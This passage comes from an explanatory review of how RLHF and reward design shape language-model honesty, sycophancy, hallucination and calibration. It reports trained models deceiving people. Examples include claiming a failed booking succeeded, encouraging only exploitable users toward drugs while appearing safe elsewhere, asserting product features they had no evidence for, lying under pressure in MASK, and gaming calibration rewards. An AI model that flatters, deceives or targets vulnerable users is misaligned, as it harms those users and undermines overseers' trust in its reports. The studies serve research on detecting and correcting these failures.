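Shapira and colleagues worked out when a preference for agreement in the reward leads to more agreement in the policy. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with a user's false claim. In the notation used for the best policy earlier, training changes this share by

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. For the user who believes in Urraca, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52, or 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%. If the policy had initially agreed with the user only 1% of the time, the same reward would have raised the share to less than 3%. A policy that already gives the same answer whatever the user believes is therefore fairly safe from this effect.

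Because the formula averages an exponential, a few agreeable answers with very high rewards can outweigh many with low ones. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the remaining tenth are charming enough to score 4. Corrections then have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.4. Gentle training (β = 10) lowers agreement slightly, from 30% to 29%, but stronger training (β = 1) raises it to 50%. A developer who checked only the average rewards would wrongly expect stronger training to reduce agreement further.

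When training is gentle, the outcome depends on average rewards, which Shapira and colleagues traced back to the raters' preferences. They compared pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, using the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters well, the reward favours agreement exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. Counting which side wins more pairs isn't enough. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine of ten pairs, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11 and the reward favours correction.

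The researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic across the full set than the supervised model it was compared with.

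Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed results. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the selected answers matched users' suggestions less often and repeated fewer of users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated more of those mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of its reinforcement learning, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. In a cleaner example from *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Google's Flan-PaLM-8B, which was fine-tuned by imitation to follow instructions, repeated users' opinions 26% more often than the PaLM-8B model it came from. Human comparisons therefore can't be the only source of sycophancy, though Sharma and colleagues point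 out that a reward model strongly opposed to it should have trained it out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

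OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

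A small change in weighting can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a correction one point more than agreement, and users' thumbs give agreement one point more. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, correction comes out 0.6 points ahead, and training takes the agreement with Urraca from 30% down to 19%. If its weight falls to 40%, agreement comes out 0.2 points ahead and rises to 34%. (OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so these are only for illustration.)

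The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment, so the sycophancy can't be attributed to the thumbs data alone. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a similar effect. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any retraining.

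OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the change. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI sided with the users. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It was a poor check on a model trained to earn thumbs-up, because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded.

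In a statement of 29 April, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and user trials go well. Until then, it had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

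### Learning which users to please

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could do. They started from Llama 3 8B, a model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. Their training method needed only individual conversations marked good or bad, not comparisons between answers. They repeated the cycle of conversation, feedback and training until the simulated users' satisfaction stopped rising.

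In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool's output and gave worse feedback when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. This is plainly dishonest, since the model's context included the failure. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft and rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them to give in.

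Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 2% of users giving this kind of feedback. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, encouraged their harmful plans, and behaved properly with everyone else. On the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, it scored no worse than before training.

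Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when up to 75% of the training data was safety data. It did improve scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

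No real people took part, and the researchers built the simulated users to be exploitable, so the results show what training would do with such users but not how common they are. Paid raters are also harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them and can learn only what works on raters in general.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to avoid it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RLHF makes models more prone to bullshit. In a simulated shop, an assistant helped a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The assistant's private information about the cheapest product showed that it had the feature, showed that it lacked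 it, or didn't cover the feature. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the feature was present, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

| Information given to the assistant | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

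The reward produced two kinds of false claim. The assistant became four times as likely to hallucinate a feature when it had no information about it. It also claimed the feature existed when the information it had been given showed otherwise.

The false claims could still have been honest if training had confused the model about the products. To check, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They then defined a Bullshit Index:

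index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly or reverse them perfectly, as they would if it lied consistently, and 1 if claims and beliefs are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The researchers found that the model's claims had changed much more than its beliefs, and that it still represented the facts but had largely stopped reporting them.

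Customers also made worse choices when the assistant paltered, or misled them with statements that were literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Checking each sentence for false claims would not catch this. In a regression on the quality of customers' decisions, the harm associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 after RLHF.

The shop is close to a worst case, because customers rated the assistant before they could find out what they had bought, and the models were small. Paltering became 57.8% more frequent there, compared with 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant and 4.1% on political questions. People also often disagreed about which answers contained the four kinds of bullshit the study counted, so the table on product features is stronger evidence than these frequencies.

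### Lying under pressure

Liang and colleagues compared the same models before and after RLHF. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark tested 30 finished models on more than 1,500 hand-written examples. Each example gives the model a task where a false statement would be convenient, such as writing a press statement or a grant proposal. The model is counted as lying if it contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and to stand by an earlier lie.

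Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples and GPT-4o in 44.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often of the ten models listed, in 26.6%. Evasive answers didn't count as lies, so the models didn't necessarily tell the truth in the remaining examples. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). A benchmark that only counts correct answers would have missed the lower honesty. Ren and colleagues infer that honesty depends more on how developers design and fine-tune a model than on its general ability. But they didn't test the models at each stage of training, so MASK can't show how much of the lying comes from RLHF. Many of the prompts also assign the model a role or ask it for misleading text, and a model that has learned to follow instructions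 will tend to comply whether or not it was rewarded for flattery.

Two methods made Llama 2 models somewhat more honest, but the models still told many lies. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score of the 7B model by 12.2% and that of the 13B model by 8.8%. Training the models' internal activations to resemble those produced under honest instructions raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively.

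### Rewarding honesty itself

A defender of human feedback can reply that raters reward what developers ask them to reward. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness first during training, so it would be unfair to blame human judgement in general for the results. The comparisons Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied give this reply some support. Community Alignment's annotators marked down validation in several of the categories where the user needed correcting, so human feedback doesn't inherently reward flattery. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4o's main reward signal had restrained sycophancy until other changes weakened that signal.

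Sharma and colleagues got Claude 2's reward model to pick less sycophantic answers without collecting any new judgements. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Much more improvement was possible. On the hardest misconceptions, when the ordinary reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers, about 75% of its picks were sycophantic. With a perfect judge, the figure would have been about 25%, so truthful answers were often available but the reward model scored sycophantic ones higher.

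None of these studies trained two models that differed only in whether raters were told to reward honesty. The closest is LLaVA-RLHF, whose raters judged hallucination in image descriptions and could check them against the images.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of the raters. Their method subtracts a penalty of β × log(m₁/m₀) when an answer agrees with a false claim, which is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. For the user who believes the mother was Urraca, the penalty is one point, and agreement stays at 30%. But someone has to know the claim is false, because a penalty on all agreement would also penalize the model for confirming that the mother was Dulce. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* describes a less direct remedy, extra fine-tuning on examples in which a statement's truth does not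 depend on the user's opinion. The extra training reduced sycophancy in Flan-PaLM models.

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't by itself remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge instructed to stress values such as empathy and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause problems, though, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

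In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to reward honesty separately from everything else. After answering, the model writes a confession reporting whether it followed its instructions or took shortcuts. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault. MASK gives some reason to expect that models can report their own faults. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked about its previous statement, its reports matched the researchers' labels of lies and honest answers 83.6% of the time.

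A confession doesn't change the incentive that shaped the original answer, so the user may still receive a false but flattering answer, followed by an admission. It also can't reveal an error that the model doesn't detect.

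## Does the reward teach a model to say when it is unsure?

A model that can't tell whether its answer is wrong may still have a good idea of how likely it is to be wrong. Whether it then does better to answer or to say "I don't know" depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A guess with probability p of being right earns, on average,

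p − L × (1 − p)

This beats an abstention whenever p is greater than L/(1 + L). For a model that is 40% sure of its answer, the better choice changes with L:

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Guessing pays above | Average score of a guess at 40% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | Abstain |

Accuracy, the usual headline score, is the case L = 0, where a wrong answer loses no points. Guessing then never scores worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is. A birthday picked at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if a grader marks every response 1 or 0 and always gives abstentions 0, the response with the best expected score is never an abstention, whatever the model believes about the answer.

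Training on such a score makes a model guess more often. Suppose a policy cannot tell the questions in a group apart, and its guesses on them are right 40% of the time. Before training, it guesses 90% of the time and abstains 10%. Putting the average scores into the formula for the best policy, with β = 0.1, gives a guessing rate of 99.8% at L = 0, 55% at L = 1 and almost zero at L = 3. A verifiable reward has the same flaw if it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is why methods such as TruthRL score abstentions above errors.

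### The penalty implied by human preferences

Raters in RLHF compare answers and never set a value for L, but their choices imply one. Only the relative distances between the three rewards affect the threshold, so

L = (r(abstain) − r(wrong)) / (r(right) − r(abstain))

In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference between two rewards is the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. Suppose raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 60% of the time. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0.41, so L is 0.14 and a guess pays as soon as the model is 12% sure. If raters instead prefer the wrong answer to the abstention 60% of the time, L becomes −0.14, and even an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more than an abstention. (These percentages are made up.)

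Errors that raters miss lower L further, because each one gets the point meant for a right answer. Suppose raters intend L = 1 but catch only a fifth of the errors, about the share that crowdworkers caught in the study by Hosking and colleagues. A wrong answer then gains 0.6 points on average, and raters would have to deduct 9 points for each error they catch to achieve the effect of L = 1.

The limited evidence suggests that the implied penalty is often below zero. In the same study, refusals lowered quality scores more than factual errors did, although a refusal isn't always an admission of ignorance. WildBench, a test in which language models grade answers to real user chats from 1 to 10, has a similar ordering. According to Kalai and colleagues, its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with some hallucinations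 or factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could easily get the lower score.

Developers can tell raters to use a different order. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking makes L positive but doesn't set its size, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

### Tests that reward guessing

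Developers also use scores on standard tests to choose between models, training data and algorithms. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but argues that developers will keep whatever raises the score, so they will keep models that guess if the score is accuracy.

The 2025 preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, reviews ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. It lists nine as marking answers simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". WildBench is the exception. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams without an option to abstain, and SWE-bench, a programming test, gives a broken patch the same score as an admission of uncertainty. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some less prominent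 tests do reward abstention. In one test of social bias, for example, a model must say whether a Christian or a Muslim seen running from an explosion planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

SimpleQA shows how much the choice of score can matter. Kalai and colleagues repeated OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5's small reasoning model, GPT-5-mini, and got similar results:

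| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini is more accurate, but the newer model scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points, so only someone who hardly minds errors would prefer o4-mini. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer (L = 1), both models score below zero, and a model that abstained on every question would have beaten them.

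When the researchers told the models that only right answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the extra answers were right. GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly, but abstaining still lowered its accuracy.

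Kalai and colleagues then asked whether a developer who looks only at scores would adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then reads both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The researchers tested this check on four leading models of the time, using all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each cell in the table below gives the average score without the check, then with it. In the last two columns, the question also included the scoring rules.

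| Model | Accuracy (L = 0) | L = 1 | L = 0, scoring stated | L = 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models but raised all four scores at L = 1. For GPT-5, these two measures imply that right answers per hundred questions fell from 49 to 42, while wrong answers fell from 44 to 14. Accuracy reflects only the seven right answers lost, not the thirty errors avoided. By the same arithmetic, the check raises the score once the penalty L exceeds about 0.2 for GPT-5 and 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, with the thresholds for the other two models in between.

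The experiment shows which choice scores higher, but not how developers choose. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini with a high rate of abstention even though this lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers don't always choose the higher headline score. Apart from its effect on scores, the check also takes more compute, because the model has to answer twice and then compare the results.

### Stating the penalty in the question

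The last two columns of the table use what Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, which puts the scoring rule for errors and abstentions in the question. One version deducts 3 points for a wrong answer. An equivalent version gives 75% credit for abstaining, and in general a penalty of L has the same effect on the decision whether to answer as a credit of L/(1 + L). Some exams for people have long worked this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mentions India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, all of which told candidates that they would lose marks for wrong answers.

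Penalties would favour the consistency check even if the model weren't told about them, as the table's second column of scores shows. The reason to state them is that people disagree about how bad an error is. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up capacity limit for a lift could kill someone. If the question doesn't state the penalty, each value of L favours a different model, and developers can argue that the chosen value is unfair to theirs. Stating it allows one model to be best at every value, by guessing freely when there is no penalty and holding back when the penalty is high.

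With one exception, each of the four models abstained more every time the stated threshold rose. Telling GPT-5 that it would lose 1 point for an error raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18 without any other change. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they answered without the check, so they were still answering many questions on which they should have abstained.

When the scoring was stated, the check improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. This result is slightly less impressive because the researchers used a different check at L = 0, where the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. That is reasonable for an exam with no penalty, but the small gains in accuracy there came from choosing between two attempts, not from abstaining.

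A bigger difficulty is that ordinary users rarely state a penalty. Someone who asks who the mother of Afonso II was doesn't add that a wrong name is three times as bad as a right one is good. Even a model that handles stated penalties perfectly needs a default for this question, and an open rubric can't test whether that default is sensible. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that tests without a stated penalty could measure whether a model recognises how serious an error would be. Their three categories also leave out answers such as "I would guess Dulce", which many users would find more helpful than a flat assertion or a refusal.

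### Calibration before and after RLHF

Even with a well-chosen penalty, a model needs a good estimate of p to abstain at the right times. Researchers can get this estimate either from the probability the model gives to the words of its answer or by asking the model how confident it is.

Pretrained models are generally fairly well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign to answers roughly match how often those answers are right. Some of the evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models label answers true or false and took the probability of "true" as their confidence, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a similar result for multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D closely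 matched how often each was right. The match was much worse after later training. In a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala (2025) pointed out that this training had also reduced hallucination.

The two changes can easily occur together. Suppose a model faces many similar questions on which option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%, and it can't tell them apart. Pretraining minimises log loss, which is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. A reward for right answers instead favours always picking A, which is right on 60% of the questions, whereas picking A 60% of the time is right on only 52%. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy moves A from 60% to 92%. The model has no more information about any individual question than before, but anyone who reads its word probabilities as confidence will think it has become more certain.

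Even a reward that judges every answer correctly can make a model's word probabilities less reliable as a measure of confidence and less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

The training may distort a model's stated confidence less than its word probabilities. According to Damani and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that when RLHF models gave their confidence as a number, it was better calibrated than their word probabilities. This was encouraging because users of commercial chatbots usually can't see word probabilities but can always ask the model how confident it is. But the finding shows only that the stated numbers were better calibrated than word probabilities that training had already distorted. Other researchers found that models also tended to overstate their confidence.

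### Reward models that favour stated confidence

One cause of this overstatement is the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. In one test, they gave a reward model two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was the better or worse one in its original pair. When the researchers put the high score on the worse answer and the low score on the better one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

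Raters probably didn't teach the models this preference directly, since the usual comparison data contain hardly any answers with a numerical confidence. The reward models may have learned to score assured language higher in general and generalized this to the numbers. That would fit the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, in which people gave higher quality scores to more assertive answers.

Leng and colleagues then examined how training against such a reward model affects the policy. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, models trained with PPO or DPO mostly stated confidence at the top of the scale, while the same models had used more of the scale after supervised fine-tuning. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these gaps, so 0 is perfect.

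By this measure, ordinary PPO did less harm than their summary suggests. For Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, calibration error fell from 0.21 to 0.17. Accuracy also rose from 72% to 76%, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy for a model that always claims to be nearly certain. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 93% before PPO and 94% after it. For Mistral 7B on the same test, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error rose slightly.

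The effect is much clearer in a version where a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the reward model could influence those scores. Llama 3 8B then got 10.5% of a set of grade-school maths problems right without showing its working, with a calibration error of 0.895. The two figures add up to 1, so the model must have given complete confidence on practically every problem, and its stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

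Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first fine-tunes the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, teaching it to prefer a high score on the answer that raters chose and a low score on the one they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during PPO:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

In this formula, r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. A good answer with a reward of 2 then gets 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. A poor answer with a reward of 0 gets −0.8 at 90% confidence and +0.8 at 10%. On CommonsenseQA, the first correction lowered Llama's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.12 and the second lowered it to 0.05, while accuracy stayed at about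 77%.

Neither correction needs an answer key, so both are easy to add to existing RLHF. But both still treat an answer as good if the reward model scores it highly. If raters mistake Urraca for the right answer, both corrections will teach the model to name her with high confidence. They make a model's confidence track expected approval, which is better than constant certainty but helps with truth only to the extent that approval matches truth.

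### Paying for accurate confidence

Where an answer key does exist, the reward can depend on how well stated confidence matches the facts. The mathematical tool for this comes from weather forecasting. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probabilities under which forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, published by Glenn Brier in 1950. If a model states confidence q, its penalty is

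(1 − q)² if the answer is right, and q² if it is wrong

Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model whose answer has a 40% chance of being right then gets an average penalty of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24 if it states 40%. If it claims 90%, the average penalty is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49, and if it claims 10%, it is 0.33. For a chance p of being right and a stated confidence q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. The squaring matters because, if the penalty were the plain distance between q and the outcome, the same model would do best by claiming 0%.

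The Brier score can't serve as the whole reward, though. A model that deliberately gives an absurd answer and states 0% confidence has a penalty of zero, which beats the 0.24 for an honest attempt. Damani and colleagues solved this by adding a point for being right:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier penalty

If the model states its true chance p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The average reward is 0.16 for an answer with a 40% chance of being right, 0.36 for one with a 60% chance, and 0 for a deliberately wrong one. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Damani and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

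The researchers tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that had only been pretrained. The training questions came from HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from two paragraphs hidden among irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

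| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the two rewards improved accuracy about equally, but only RLCR made the model's stated confidence reliable. On the other datasets, the reward for right answers alone made calibration worse than before training. This reward gave no credit for admitting doubt. It came from an answer key, so human raters' preference for confident answers can't explain the worse calibration.

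Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward rather than from having the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a number. Prompting the other trained model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was just 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis. A second model trained to judge the first one's answers had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, nearly as good as full RLCR, but this method required running two large models and did slightly worse than RLCR on the other datasets.

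An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. A model would have this error if it gave 80% confidence for every answer and was right 59% of the time. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence the model gave to each distinct one. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but went above it on other datasets, so the model sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory answers.

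### Choosing which way to err

A stated confidence lets each user choose their own threshold. Someone who considers an error three times as bad as a right answer is good can ignore every answer below 75%. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this connection between penalties and scoring rules is exact. The reward is equivalent to a weighted total of scores from quizzes at every threshold t between 0 and 1, where the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t). Stating a confidence of c amounts to answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it.

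If the weight is 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² in total and a wrong one earns −c², which is the RLCR reward. RLCR thus gives more weight to quizzes with smaller penalties for wrong answers. If every threshold has the same weight, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). Tan and colleagues proved that, as long as no weight is negative, a model can't gain by misstating its confidence or by answering wrongly on purpose.

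The weights affect which errors in stated confidence the reward penalizes more. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Under RLCR, stating 90% or 50% confidence scores 0.04 points lower than stating 70%. With equal weights, stating 90% scores 0.13 lower and stating 50% scores 0.05 lower. Since trained models never match the ideal exactly, the equal-weight reward should push them towards caution.

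Tan and colleagues ordered eight rewards from those that tolerate overconfidence to those that punish it most, and trained three small open models with them. The reward for right answers alone, at the tolerant end, produced the most overconfident models. Overconfidence generally fell as the rewards punished it more. One combination of model and dataset did not follow this pattern, apparently because many answers were in an invalid format. On a set of maths problems, both RLCR's reward and the equal-weight one left a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters well calibrated.

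Rewards outside this family can encourage a model to give up on hard questions. If the Brier penalty counts double, an answer with honest confidence earns p(2p − 1) on average, where p is the chance that it is right. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better by giving up and stating 0%, which earns zero. A logarithmic penalty has the same effect below about 65%. The table shows the accuracy of the same Qwen model on questions like those Damani and colleagues used, some of which are much harder than others because paragraphs are missing.

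| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. In some cases the model gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which looks a lot like honest abstention. With the double penalty, the model gives up when it is less than 50% sure, the same cutoff that a score with L = 1 rewards. But on a set of advanced maths problems, the double penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty, although the model trained only for right answers solved 53% of the easiest ones.

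A reward with the right mathematical properties doesn't guarantee a good result either, because the proofs show which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not produce that behaviour. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy as largely similar across the eight rewards that passed their test. On those same advanced problems, however, the equal-weight reward reached only 33% on the easiest group, 20 points below the reward for right answers alone.

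When a question can't be answered from the information given, a model could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with confidence near zero. If the answer key lists only the original answer, the first response is marked wrong and gets a reward of −1 under RLCR, while the guess gets about 0. The model therefore learns to guess with low confidence instead of withholding the guess. Its calibration error can be zero even if all these guesses are wrong. Kalai and colleagues think it may often be better not to show users such answers, because some people disregard low-confidence warnings.

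## What does the training cost in other skills?

The double penalty for misplaced confidence severely reduced a small model's accuracy on the maths problems it was training on. Training with human feedback can also lower performance on tasks the reward doesn't cover, an effect called the alignment tax, which appeared in InstructGPT.

A language model uses one set of weights for every task, so a training step that makes a preferred answer to a customer's question more likely also shifts the probabilities the model uses to translate French. Nothing in the reward corrects the translation if it gets worse. OpenAI attributed this loss of skill on other tasks, called the "alignment tax", to aligning its models only on customers' tasks. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would lead people to choose unaligned models that were better at other things.

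### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested without worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning about numbers in a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
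| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
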